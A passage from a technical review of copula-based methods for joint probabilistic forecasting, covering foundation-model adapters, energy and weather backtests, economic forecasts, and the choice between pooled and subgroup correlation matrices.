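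Baron and colleagues tried a small version, with networks that read up to the last 128 values of a series and predict ρ. They trained the networks to minimise the variogram score over eight horizons, with marginals from Chronos-Bolt, and tested them on four groups of series from a collection they hadn't used for training. The best network, a recurrent one, beat the simple estimate of ρ on three of the four. It often worked about as well with marginals from TiRex and TimesFM without retraining, which suggests that one trained copula could serve several forecasters. Adding a second parameter that lowers all the correlations between horizons by the same factor did not help. The networks were trained and tested on the same score, so a test on the energy score or on totals would be more convincing.

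Attentional copulas are more flexible. They use a transformer's attention mechanism to describe dependence among any number of variables and times, without assuming a Gaussian form. *TACTiS-2* (Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) simplified the approach so that the number of distribution parameters grows linearly with the number of variables instead of factorially. Choi and colleagues cite *CopuAdapt*, a 2026 workshop paper by Benjamin Redhead and colleagues that applies an attentional copula as an adapter for multivariate forecasting. Choi and colleagues plan to train lightweight dependence models and compare them with their simple couplings.

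*Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) also trains in two stages, but with its own marginal model. It freezes that model's weights before training the copula, and reports that the quality of the marginals matters as much as the copula. A comparison with another copula model isolates the effect of the dependence model only if both use the same frozen marginals.

Other adapters also change the marginals, so testing them doesn't isolate the effect of modelling dependence. *Tafsut* (2026) uses information about other variables to correct a frozen model's quantiles. This can improve or worsen the marginals, but it doesn't produce scenarios. *AdaPTS* (Benechehab, Feofanov and colleagues, 2025) transforms the input variables so that a model for single series can handle several together.

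*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) comes closer to a joint forecast. Official statistics are often revised after publication, and the paper's adapter forecasts the first published figure and the later revised figure together. The adapter adds a correlated normal error to the median of a frozen Chronos-2. It fits this error on past forecasts using only the data available at the time, which is also what a copula of forecast errors needs. But the adapter replaces Chronos-2's marginals with normal distributions, so its results do not isolate the effect of the correlation.

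### History in place of forecast errors

Choi et al. and Baron et al. estimate dependence from the raw series instead of from PITs of past forecasts, which usually gives different correlations. Choi et al. acknowledge that better scores do not prove that a coupling has recovered the true conditional copula.

Neither study tests the alternative of rerunning a frozen model at past origins, without any training, and computing the PITs. In the hourly transformer task, the 12 separate stretches of 168 hours could supply at most 12 non-overlapping vectors of errors, and the earliest forecasts would have almost no history to work from. Twelve vectors are far too few to estimate an unrestricted correlation matrix but might be enough for one persistence parameter. TimesFM's pretraining data also included the M4 series, so its errors on them may be smaller than on new data.

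The version that Yao, Zhang and colleagues label "residual AR(1)" had a skill of 0.530 with exponential tails, below the 0.545 of the version estimated from history. They do not describe how they fitted the residual version, so this is weak evidence about correlations of true forecast errors.

Any of these estimates can fail when the dependence changes. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their assumption that the correlations between variables are the same at every horizon. A forecaster with a long record of a stable process has more reason to trust historical correlations than one with 73 weeks of epidemic data.

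These scores do not measure the quality of decisions. A decision that depends on one quantity at one time gains nothing from coupling, because the marginals are the same. A decision about peak load may gain more than the 2.5% improvement in the energy score suggests, since the CRPS of the maximum improved by 26%. Even a small gain in CRPS can matter, as the earlier calculation for a twelve-month total showed. None of these experiments tests decisions directly, by using each set of scenarios to plan something, such as a battery schedule, and comparing the resulting costs.

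## Evidence from real forecasting records

In a backtest, forecasts are made for past dates using only information available at the time, then scored against the outcomes. The marginal forecasts have all the errors that occur in real use, whereas in most simulations they are either correct or wrong in one chosen way. Conditions also change during the record, as they did in 2008 and 2020.

This realism makes the results harder to interpret. As in the experiments with fixed marginals, a copula may score well only because it compensates for marginals that are too narrow. A backtest is also limited to the recessions that occurred, while a simulation can repeat a recession thousands of times.

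### Wind and solar farms

The 2007 study by Pinson and colleagues covers a 21 MW onshore wind farm in Denmark from March 2001 to April 2003. Its hourly forecasts form about 16,900 series, but neighbouring series overlap so much that the record contains only about 390 separate 43-hour periods.

They first checked whether the normal scores looked normal. Averaged over the 43 horizons, the scores had a mean of 0.002, a standard deviation of 0.95, a skewness of −0.20 and an excess kurtosis of 0.36. Skewness and excess kurtosis are zero for a normal distribution, so the scores are skewed slightly to the left and have slightly heavy tails. Pinson and colleagues attribute this to marginal forecasts that are less reliable when the farm produces little power. The check covers one horizon at a time, so it can't show that the scores are jointly normal.

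The main test drew 10,000 scenarios per forecast and counted how many fell between each pair of neighbouring quantiles of the marginal forecast. The shares were close to the intended 5%, so the procedure roughly preserves the marginals. The test does not measure joint skill, because it does not use the actual wind power, and scenarios with every correlation set to zero would pass it equally well.

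The evidence on dependence comes from two snapshots of the running covariance matrix. After 300 hours, forecast errors at lead times of 12 to 32 hours were strongly correlated. After 2,500 hours, this pattern had disappeared. Pinson and colleagues suggest that the point forecasts had missed a daily cycle in the wind, and they see the change as a reason to keep updating the matrix. They may be right, but each snapshot mostly reflects the previous eight days or so, and one or two weather systems could produce such a difference by chance.

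Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi (2016), in *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power*, extended the method to three neighbouring solar installations in Australia, using about 800 days of hourly data. They built the marginal forecasts on half the record and evaluated them on the other half. They tried a correlation matrix estimated from a long record and one updated every day. The benchmarks were scenarios drawn from the marginals alone, normal distributions centred on point forecasts, and a version of the long-run distribution. They judged the Gaussian copula's advantage over these benchmarks adequate and left the search for the best copula family to later work.

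### A grid with hundreds of sites

Zhang and colleagues forecast the electricity load in six zones and the output of 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms on the grid of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which serves the central United States. The forecasts run 48 hours ahead, and the tests cover one week in each of the first nine months of 2019. For every forecast, they drew 200 scenarios from a Gaussian copula and another 200 from the same marginals, treating the variables as independent.

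They did this for four marginal models, all of which use weather forecasts. The table shows the percentage by which the copula improved the scores of the best model (a transformer network) and of a simple linear model. A negative number means the copula made the score worse. The "total" is the sum over all zones or farms for each hour.

| Quantity | Marginal model | Energy score of the total | Variogram score of the total, between hours | Variogram score between sites | Energy score of all sites and hours |
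|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Transformer | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Load | Linear | 8.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Wind | Transformer | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Wind | Linear | 18.9 | 13.8 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Solar | Transformer | 6.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Solar | Linear | 20.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The energy score of the total improved for all 12 combinations of model and quantity, by 2 to 20%. The energy score for all sites and hours together barely changed, and in four of the 12 cases the copula made it slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that with very many quantities this score is sensitive almost only to means and variances, which a copula does not change. They summarise the gains in variogram score as 0.4 to 5%, but the full range is wider, since both linear models gained more than 13% for wind and one of the network models got slightly worse for solar.

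These gains appeared even though the wind correlation matrix has far more entries than can be estimated reliably from the record. A total depends on the sum of all the correlations, so many of the errors in the entries cancel. The same matrix will probably help less with scenarios for two particular farms.

The copula helped the linear model much more than the transformer, probably because of the marginals as well as the dependence. Zhang and colleagues note that the linear models failed to follow the daily cycle in load and solar power. This failure affects every site at once, so it produces strong correlation in the normal scores, and the copula widens the distribution of the total to allow for it. For wind, adding the copula lowered the linear model's score for the total from 32,099 to 26,033, almost as good as the transformer's 25,695 without a copula. For load, the linear model with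 the copula scored 46,697 and the transformer without one scored 17,929, so the choice of marginal model mattered much more than the copula.

Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations Through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, studied total solar output directly. They suppose that a grid operator buys separate forecasts for 751 solar sites on the same grid and needs one for the whole fleet. They estimated the correlations between sites from 11 months of 2019 and tested on the remaining month, excluding the night and the hours of very low output around sunrise and sunset.

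The copula was compared with two extremes. One treats the sites as independent. The other adds up the same quantile at every site, so the fleet's 75% quantile is the sum of the sites' 75% quantiles. This amounts to assuming that all sites always do well or badly together.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Coverage of 60% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites | 13.7% | 874 | 7.3% | 440 |
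| Gaussian copula | 78.2% | 7,438 | 50.4% | 3,849 |
| Sum of quantiles | 97.2% | 14,727 | 80.2% | 7,404 |

Assuming independence produces 90% intervals that contain the total only about one time in seven. They are too narrow because the errors of 751 independent sites would nearly cancel. Dependence doesn't have to be strong to cause this failure. For a large fleet of similar sites with normal errors, the width of an interval is roughly proportional to the square root of the average correlation. The copula's 90% intervals are about half as wide as the quantile sums, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.25, yet they are 8.5 times as wide as the intervals that assume independence.

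The copula's coverage is still about 10 percentage points too low at every level. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to the site forecasts, which consistently missed the output in the last hour before sunset. At 3 p.m. the copula's intervals almost never contained the total. This bias may also have raised the estimated correlations. As in the wind-farm study, the estimator does not subtract the average normal score, so an error that all sites share increases them and widens the intervals. If so, the wider intervals partly masked the error in the marginals.

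One month is a short test period. The two MISO studies also use outcomes from the same public collection, so they are not independent evidence. Moradi and colleagues describe their data as synthetic, so at least some of the output series probably come from models instead of meters. Errors at real sites could be less regular.

### More flexible alternatives for wind

Bessa (2016), in *On the Quality of the Gaussian Copula for Multi-temporal Decision-making Problems*, tested the Gaussian copula on wind-power forecasts at successive hours. The benchmark was vine copulas, which can give each pair of hours its own kind of dependence. Bessa judged the copulas by the quality of the trajectories they produced for decisions that span several hours, and concluded that a Gaussian copula with a suitable covariance matrix was good enough.

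Zhang and colleagues list Bessa's work among the studies that used exponential decay for the correlation matrix. That form needs only one or two parameters, while a full vine over 43 hours needs at least 903. Bessa's result therefore supports a simple and stable description of dependence, but it does not show that a full correlation matrix would do as well. A one-parameter Gaussian copula also slightly beat a vine in the experiments with fixed quantile forecasts.

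Neural networks that generate whole scenarios are stronger competitors to the copula. *Normalizing Flow-based Day-Ahead Wind Power Scenario Generation* (2022) compares a Gaussian copula with a normalizing flow and a Wasserstein GAN on every day of 2019. The flow is a network that turns normal random numbers into scenarios through a series of reversible steps. The GAN trains one network to generate scenarios and another to tell them from real data. The flow had the best average energy score and the copula the worst, probably because some of the copula's scenarios were outliers. All three did much better than scenarios taken from past days without regard to the forecast.

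The flow learns the marginals and the dependence together, so its lead over the copula could come from either. Outliers suggest it comes from the marginals, particularly their tails, because changing the correlations alone has only a small effect on the energy score. A fair test of the copula would reorder the flow's values to match the copula's ranks, as Yao, Zhang and colleagues did with PathFM.

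### Five weather variables at the same station

*Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* used a Gaussian copula to join 48-hour forecasts of minimum and maximum temperature, pressure, wind speed and precipitation at the same place. The forecasts came from an eight-member ensemble for the north-western United States. For each variable and station, a statistical model fitted to the latest 40 days with complete data turned the ensemble into a calibrated distribution. Each station's correlations came from 2007 data, and the test covered 2008.

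The table compares results at Seattle–Tacoma airport and across all 60 stations. The reliability index measures how far the outcomes' ranks among the scenarios depart from a uniform distribution, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Energy score, airport | Reliability index, airport | Energy score, 60 stations | Reliability index, 60 stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.938 | 0.185 | 0.881 | 0.161 |
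| Calibrated, independent | 0.637 | 0.047 | 0.586 | 0.071 |
| Calibrated, Gaussian copula | 0.636 | 0.019 | 0.585 | 0.066 |

Calibrating the marginals lowered the energy score by about a third, and adding the copula lowered it by another 0.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of calibration because the raw ensemble has only eight members. With the formula used here, even a perfect forecast would score 12.5% worse if represented by eight random scenarios, which could account for about a quarter of the improvement from calibration. The remaining improvement would still be far larger than the copula's.

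The ten correlations at the airport were weak. The largest, between minimum and maximum temperature, was 0.24, and most were below 0.15 in absolute value. For correlations this small, the approximation in the previous section predicts a gain in energy score of just under 0.2%, which matches the observed gain. In preliminary tests, letting the correlations change over time brought no noticeable further gain.

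The reliability index is better evidence that the copula helped. At the airport it fell by more than half, although 271 days is a small sample. The improvement across all 60 stations was much smaller, from 0.071 to 0.066.

### Annual and quarterly economic forecasts

Mogliani and Odendahl tested their method on three sets of economic data. In each, a forecaster has distributions for individual months or quarters and needs a distribution for a longer period. They compared the Gaussian copula with independent draws from the same marginals.

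The first application uses 101 monthly US series covering output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. From these, 650 pairs were drawn at random, and each series in a pair was forecast from the past values of both, giving 1,300 forecasting exercises. The monthly forecasts were then converted to quarterly ones and scored from 2005 to 2019. The copula's average gain grew with the horizon, reaching about 5% in CRPS and 10% in the tail-weighted CRPS. A test of equal accuracy found a significant difference in more than half of the exercises, mostly in the copula's favour.

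The second application forecasts US inflation. The marginals are distributions of the year-on-year inflation rate for each of the next 12 months, and the target is average inflation over the calendar year. The correlations were estimated from a moving window of 121 forecast origins, and the evaluation covers 37 annual forecasts, for 1986 to 2022. The copula improved CRPS by 9% and the tail-weighted version by 21%, both significant at the 1% level. In 2001 and 2011, the independent forecast gave the actual inflation rate zero probability.

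The third converts Tobias Adrian and colleagues' published quarterly forecasts of US economic growth to annual averages for 2002 to 2015. The correlations initially came from only 32 forecast origins. The CRPS improved by 2.5%, the tail-weighted CRPS by 2.3%, and the score for the 10% quantile by 25%.

A simple calculation shows how well these gains fit the theory. For the first two applications, suppose the forecast error after *h* months is the sum of *h* independent monthly surprises. This is a fair description because the first application predicts cumulative growth, and year-on-year inflation rates in neighbouring months share 11 of their 12 monthly price changes. For the third, suppose the errors of neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.55, in the middle of the range Mogliani and Odendahl estimated, and that the correlation decays geometrically. With normal errors, the expected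 and measured gains are as follows.

| Application | Standard deviation under independence | Expected gain in CRPS | Measured gain in CRPS | Expected gain for the 10% quantile | Measured gain for the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly average, months 10 to 12 | 41% too low | 5% | about 5% | 15% | not given |
| Average inflation over the year | 65% too low | 13% | 9% | 33% | 28% |
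| Annual economic growth | 29% too low | 2.4% | 2.5% | 8% | 25% |

The CRPS gains are close to what the correlations predict, so the Gaussian copula seems to work about as well on these real errors as on ideal ones. The exception is the 10% quantile for economic growth. The quantile score penalizes an outcome below that quantile nine times as heavily per unit as one above it, so a severe recession can dominate the average score over 14 years. The copula's wider distribution for 2008 covered the recession better, and the 25% figure probably depends heavily on that year. Mogliani and Odendahl consider this sample too short for formal tests.

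All three applications use revised economic data, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. The copula and the independent forecasts both have this advantage, so it should affect their absolute scores more than the difference between them.

### Joint falls in employment and production

Ng and Tao used archived data releases to reconstruct what forecasters could see each month, which avoided the problem of revisions. They forecast the probability that US employment and industrial production would both fall in the next month. They made 231 monthly forecasts, 171 for October 2005 to December 2019 and 60 for 2020 to 2024. They took the marginals from a vector autoregression with 14 economic variables and modeled the dependence between the shocks with a vine copula built from Gaussian pairs.

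The score is the Brier loss, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if both series fell and 0 if not.

| Method | 2005–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted copula, 14 variables | 0.0446 | 0.1146 |
| Independent shocks, same marginals | 0.0408 | 0.1019 |
| Fitted correlations, PITs recomputed with the latest model | 0.0454 | 0.1424 |
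| Fitted copula, 3 variables | 0.0495 | 0.1059 |
| Stationary vine with some pairs set to independence | 0.0471 | 0.0940 |

The independence assumption outperformed the fitted copula in both periods, by 9% and 11%. Both methods use the same marginals, so the difference comes entirely from how they model dependence. This is the clearest evidence against estimated correlations in any of these records, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

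Joint falls are uncommon, so a few months determine which method ranks higher. The total difference in Brier loss between the two methods is 0.65 over the 171 forecasts before 2020 and 0.76 over the 60 later ones. A single confident forecast that turns out wrong can add as much as 1 to a method's total loss.

Even a perfect copula's advantage over independence would be hard to detect on such an event. Suppose the marginals are exactly right and the shocks have a correlation of 0.6. If each series has an even chance of falling, the true joint probability is 35%, while assuming independence gives 25%. That error raises the expected loss by 0.010 per forecast, but the monthly difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.098. It would take about 350 forecasts for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, or about 700 if each series has only a 10% chance of falling. Ng and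 Tao have 231 in all, so the better method could easily have the higher average loss over their record.

Estimation noise is another possible reason. In the later period, a vine that drops some of its pairs has the lowest loss in the table, as one would expect if weak correlations added more noise than information. But the same vine did worse than the fitted copula before 2020, and it models changes over time differently, so the comparison is inconclusive.

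Errors in the marginals could also make the independent forecast score better. If the model gives each of two series a 50% chance of falling when the true chances are lower, the joint probability is too high even under independence, and a positive correlation raises it further. If the true joint probability is 20%, a forecast of 35% has an expected extra Brier loss of 0.023, compared with 0.0025 for the independent forecast of 25%. Wrongly assuming independence would then partly cancel the error in the marginals. A forecaster cannot tell from the Brier loss alone whether this happened, but can check by comparing each series' average forecast probability of falling with how often it fell.

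The marginals were the main source of uncertainty. Before 2020, leaving out the uncertainty in the current marginal forecasts would have reduced the typical standard error of the joint probability to 31% of its full value. The extra variance from keeping old PITs was only about 2% of the total. After 2020, the 95% intervals for the joint probability had a median length of 0.9999, so the typical interval ran from almost 0 to almost 1. The pandemic's shocks were so large that a model with constant variances and normal errors could no longer give useful probabilities.

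Adding 11 variables to the three-variable model lowered the loss by 10% before 2020, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. After 2020, the three-variable model did better. Most of the extra variables' effect comes through the marginals.

### Agreement and conflict with the simulations

Results on real records match the simulations most closely for forecasts of totals and averages. Mogliani and Odendahl's CRPS gains of 2.5 to 9% on real data are close to those in their simulations of persistent series. The growth forecasts support their finding that a short record is enough for a few horizons, since 32 origins gave the expected improvement. On the MISO grid, the energy score computed over all quantities together was as insensitive to dependence as the earlier calculations suggested.

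The evidence conflicts mainly on whether to assume independence or estimate a copula for rare joint events. Ng and Tao's fitted copulas worked well in their main simulations, but independence scored better on real data. Their simulations with heavy-tailed shocks and normal marginals, where the method failed, are probably a better guide to 2020.

In the employment and production forecasts, keeping the old PITs gave a lower loss than recomputing them, whereas recomputing had a small advantage in simulations. The difference was small before 2020 and 20% afterwards, when the assumption of a stable process was least believable.

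## One correlation matrix or one for each subgroup

Fitting a separate latent correlation matrix for each season, weather regime, region or product type can capture differences in dependence, but leaves fewer cases for estimating each matrix. A fair test compares these matrices with a pooled matrix and the independent baseline, using the same marginal forecasts for all three.

When the subgroups are regions or products, each contributes its own series. Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly sales of 50 products eight weeks ahead. Each product has an 8 × 8 matrix of correlations between weeks. The retailer can pool all 50 products to estimate a single matrix, or estimate one for food and another for clothing. With 20 forecast origins, the 50 products give 1,000 error vectors but far fewer independent ones, because a public holiday or a cold week affects many products at once.

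The forecaster must know the subgroup when issuing the forecast. Season and region are always known, and a weather regime is known if it is defined from the forecast, as in "days with predicted wind above 10 m/s". Grouping past cases by what happened after the forecast distorts the correlations. For example, if two errors are independent, their correlation on days when their sum was positive is −0.47.

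### Bias against noise

Near a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an estimate from *n* independent cases is about (1 − 0.5²)²/*n* = 0.5625/*n*. With 400 cases in four groups of 100, a subgroup estimate has a variance of 0.0056 and a pooled estimate 0.0014. The pooled estimate also has a bias, the difference δ between the subgroup's true correlation and the average. The subgroup estimate has the smaller mean squared error only if

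$$\delta^2>\frac{0.5625}{100}-\frac{0.5625}{400}=0.0042,$$

so the true correlations must differ from the average by more than about 0.065.

Noise distorts a whole matrix more than a single correlation. If 24 hourly errors are independent, every combination of them, scaled to unit length, has a variance of 1. In a matrix estimated from 400 cases, these variances appear to range from about 0.57 to 1.55, and with 100 cases from about 0.26 to 2.2. In the smaller sample, some combinations therefore seem to have about a quarter of their true variance, and scenarios drawn from the matrix will almost never show large errors in those combinations.

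If there are more quantities than cases, some linear combinations of the quantities have an estimated variance of zero. Three years of daily forecasts provide 1,095 error vectors, enough for a non-singular correlation matrix of 672 quantities (14 regions by 48 half-hours). Splitting the vectors by season leaves about 274 for each matrix, so all four matrices are singular. The forecaster can still draw scenarios using a singular matrix, as described earlier, but cannot compute a log score because the copula has no density.

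### Miscalibration that looks like dependence

Differences in marginal calibration between subgroups can also create correlation in the pooled data. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups, and within each, two quantities have uncorrelated normal scores with variance 1. In one group both scores average +0.5 because the forecasts are too low, and in the other both average −0.5. In the pooled data each score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and their covariance is 0.25, so their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although it is 0 within each group.

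Separate matrices correctly give zero if the estimator subtracts each group's average score, which Pinson and colleagues do not do. It is better to correct the forecasts in each group first, and then one pooled matrix is enough.

Differences in spread between subgroups cause a similar problem. Suppose the normal scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on stormy days, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the pooled correlation is 0.74 instead of the average of 0.5, because the larger errors on stormy days carry more weight. Before comparing matrices, a forecaster should check the mean and spread of the normal scores in every subgroup.

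In *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?*, Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove a general result behind the first example. Mixing a distribution with a shifted copy of itself can change the copula, even though both parts have the same one. Therefore, no scoring rule can reliably identify the best copula without taking the marginals into account. If all the competing forecasts have the correct marginals, any strictly proper score will work.

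### Averages of subgroup and pooled matrices

The forecaster can also combine the two estimates:

$$R_g(w)=w\,\hat R_g+(1-w)\,\hat R_{\text{pooled}},\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

This average is always a valid correlation matrix. Its diagonal entries are *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1, and the variance it gives to any weighted sum of the quantities is an average of two non-negative variances. If the pooled matrix is non-singular and *w* is below 1, the average is also non-singular, so averaging repairs the four seasonal matrices above.

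For a correlation near 0.5 and four subgroups of 100, the best weight on a subgroup's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + 0.0042), where τ is the root mean square difference between the subgroups' true correlations and their average. The table gives the typical error of each estimate.

| Typical difference τ | Pooled | Separate | Best weight *w* | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.038 |
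| 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.18 | 0.046 |
| 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| 0.15 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.84 | 0.070 |

Averaging the pooled and separate estimates helps most when they are about equally good. In practice τ is unknown, so the weight has to be estimated and the gains will be somewhat smaller. A single weight for all groups and correlations is the safest choice with short records.

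### Structured and changing matrices

Estimating fewer parameters in each subgroup also reduces noise. *Uncertainty quantification for critical energy systems during compound extremes via BMW-GAM* (2026) uses inference for margins and models correlations with Matérn functions, which have only a few parameters and decline with distance in space and time. The only unrestricted part of its correlation model is a 3 × 3 matrix with three correlations. *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power* (2022) uses a version of the graphical lasso, which sets weak conditional dependencies to exactly zero. The remaining dependencies were consistent with the locations of the power plants and load zones.

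The correlations can also vary smoothly with conditions, so the forecaster doesn't need to define groups. Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues (2022), in *Additive Covariance Matrix Models*, do this for electricity demand net of local generation in the 14 regions of Great Britain's grid. They list the regions in a fixed order and regress each region's error on the errors of the regions before it. Any regression coefficients and any positive residual variances produce a valid covariance matrix, so all 105 parameters can depend on the time of day, the season or the weather. Gioia and colleagues note that the covariance functions with changing parameters in Browell, Gilbert and Fasiolo (2022), *Covariance structures for high-dimensional energy forecasting*, sometimes give invalid matrices that need adjusting.

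Wang, Shen and Liu (2017), in *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors*, let the data define the groups. They fit a mixture of several multivariate normal distributions to the actual output and the forecasts of multiple wind farms together. Each component has its own covariance matrix. When a new forecast *y* arrives, the weight of component *m* changes from ω<sub>m</sub> to

$$\omega_m'=\frac{\omega_m N_m(y)}{\sum_l \omega_l N_l(y)},$$

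where *N*<sub>m</sub>(*y*) is the density that component *m* gives to the forecast. A forecast of strong wind raises the weight of the components in which strong-wind forecasts are common, so the dependence between the farms' errors changes too. The marginals change at the same time, so this is a full joint model and not a copula added to existing forecasts.

The running average described earlier adapts to recent errors rather than to current conditions. *Wind Energy* (2013) extends it to several locations and lead times at once. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* uses a recurrent neural network to vary a factor-structured covariance matrix over time.

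A "dynamic" model does not always have changing correlations. Zito and Kowal (2025), in *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series*, build a Gaussian copula from a few common factors that evolve over time. The rules for that evolution and the effects of the factors on each series stay constant, so once the record is long enough, the latent forecast errors at a given horizon have the same correlations in a recession as in a boom. Zito and Kowal report that their model forecasts Australian crime counts and US economic series better than popular alternatives, but this does not show that correlations differ between regimes.

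### Choosing with held-out forecasts

The most direct way to compare matrices is the *copula log score*, the negative logarithm of the copula density at the outcome. For a Gaussian copula, it is one forecast's term in the log-likelihood ℓ<sub>C</sub> given earlier, with the sign reversed. Lower is better, and the independent baseline always scores zero. With a correlation of 0.6, normal scores of (1, 1) give −0.60, while (1, −1) gives 1.28. The matrix therefore beats the baseline when these two errors have the same sign, and does worse by a larger margin when they have opposite signs.

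The forecaster estimates every candidate matrix from past origins, scores the next block of forecasts, adds that block to the record and repeats. Separate matrices always score better on the data used for estimation. For 24 quantities and four groups, they have 828 more parameters than a pooled matrix, and would raise the log-likelihood of that data by more than 400 even if the groups were identical. The forecaster also needs to choose the weight *w* on data outside the final test.

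The next step is a paired test of the score differences, such as the Diebold–Mariano test, with a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring origins. Small differences take a lot of data to detect. If the true correlation in a subgroup is 0.565 and the pooled matrix has 0.5, using the true value improves the average log score by 0.005. This gain would reach twice its standard error after about 1,450 independent forecasts. If the true correlation is 0.7, about 100 are enough. For one correlation, a test on a few hundred forecasts can therefore detect large differences between subgroups but not differences near the break-even point of 0.065. Detection is easier with many correlations because the gains add up.

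If the marginals may also differ, Fissler and Hoga propose testing them first, and comparing the copula scores only if that test finds no difference. They choose the critical values so that the two steps together have the intended rate of false alarms. In their simulations, the copula comparison detected differences more often when the marginals were less seriously wrong. They used the method on stock-market indices from several countries to compare two kinds of model with changing dependence. The models forecast the marginals equally well, but the DCC-GARCH model, in which correlations respond to recent returns, had the better copula score in the test.

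### Wind vectors

Published studies rarely compare an identity matrix, a pooled matrix and subgroup matrices using the same marginals. Studies of wind vector forecasts come close to this comparison. A wind vector has an east–west and a north–south component, so there is only one correlation to model.

Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012), in *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, studied 48-hour forecasts at 79 stations in the Pacific Northwest. They sorted 23,250 forecasts from 2007 by predicted wind direction and found that the correlation between the components changed strongly from one direction to another. Instead of keeping eight separate estimates, they fitted a smooth curve,

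$$\rho=r\cos(k\theta+\varphi)+s,$$

where θ is the direction of the average ensemble forecast. For the whole region, *k* = 2, *r* = 0.20 and *s* = −0.15, so the correlation ranges from −0.35 to 0.05. The curve gives more weight to directions with more data, which is important at single stations where the wind rarely blows from some directions.

In 2008, the model had an energy score of 2.01 with one set of parameters for the region, compared with 2.43 for a version that treated the components as independent. With separate parameters for each station, the scores were 1.87 and 2.28. These gains of 17 to 18% are too large to come from the correlation. If the variances were right, ignoring a correlation of −0.35 would raise the energy score by only about 0.4%.

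The published scores suggest another cause. For any calibrated normal forecast, the energy score is 0.71 times the average distance between the forecast mean and the outcome. The ratio was 0.72 for the regional model with correlation and 0.87 for the independent model, as if its standard deviation were more than twice the correct value. Schuhen and colleagues also found that the independent forecast's spread was too large, but attributed this to the missing correlation. The study shows that dependence varies with wind direction, but it does not reliably measure how much accounting for this improves forecasts, and it does not include a model with a constant correlation.

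Lang, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework*, ran a cleaner test at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They fitted the models on four years of data and tested them on the next two, with forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. All the models below use the same formulas for the means and variances:

- The correlation is zero.
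- The correlation follows a smooth seasonal curve.
- The correlation also depends on the predicted wind direction.
- The correlation depends on season, predicted direction and predicted speed.

In alpine valleys, the most flexible model beat the assumption of zero correlation by about 1% on the energy score and 5% on the log score of the whole joint forecast. It showed no clear gain in the plains or the Alpine foreland. At Innsbruck, in a valley, the seasonal correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.48. The seasonal model had the best energy score there, but the most flexible model had a slightly better log score. At Hamburg, the seasonal correlations were near zero. At both places, using the correlation from the raw weather ensemble was slightly worse than assuming zero.

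Lang and colleagues suggest that the valley forecasts are poor, so their errors retain local wind patterns that better forecasts would have predicted. This fits the earlier example in which a forecaster who misses a shared weather signal has correlated errors. Improving the means and variances helped more. Using both predicted wind components to forecast each one lowered the energy score at Innsbruck by about 7%. They consider separate forecasts of the two components a reasonable simplification with little loss of skill.

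*Copula-based models for spatially dependent cylindrical data* (2026) compares all three choices for wind speed and direction in Germany: independence, a constant copula, and a copula whose strength depends on weather variables. In ten-fold cross-validation, letting the copula vary improved the forecasts, and a varying Gumbel copula scored best on every measure. With a constant Clayton copula, dependence seemed strongest at low values, but this pattern disappeared once the weather variables were included. As in the two-group example above, mixing different conditions had created a false pattern of dependence. In a real forecast, the weather variables would also have to be predicted, which would probably reduce the gain.

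### Templates from similar dates

The Sim Schaake method mentioned earlier, which takes its ranks from past days with similar forecasts, creates a new subgroup for every forecast. Schefzik (2015), in *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle*, measures how much today's ensemble forecast resembles the one for a past date by

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\bar x_\ell-\bar x_\ell')^2+\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(s_\ell-s_\ell')^2}.$$

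Here *L* is the number of quantities, *x̄* is the ensemble mean and *s* is the ensemble standard deviation for each quantity. Symbols with a dash refer to the past date. The rank patterns come from the 50 dates with the smallest Δ. The formula uses only forecasts, so the subgroup is known when the forecast is issued. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) describes a version that compares means and variances over all forecast horizons.

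Schefzik tested the method on one-day-ahead temperature forecasts for Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest over 3,985 days. All the methods in the table reorder the same 50 quantiles.

| Source of ranks | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Random (independent) | 1.976 | 0.323 |
| Randomly chosen past dates | 1.998 | 0.300 |
| Raw ensemble | 1.957 | 0.270 |
| Past dates with similar forecasts | 1.952 | 0.265 |

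Using similar dates improved the energy score by 1.2% and the variogram score by 18% compared with assuming independence. Random dates gave a worse energy score than independence, and a calibration check indicated that they made the cities' temperatures too strongly related. Using 80 dates instead of 50 changed little.

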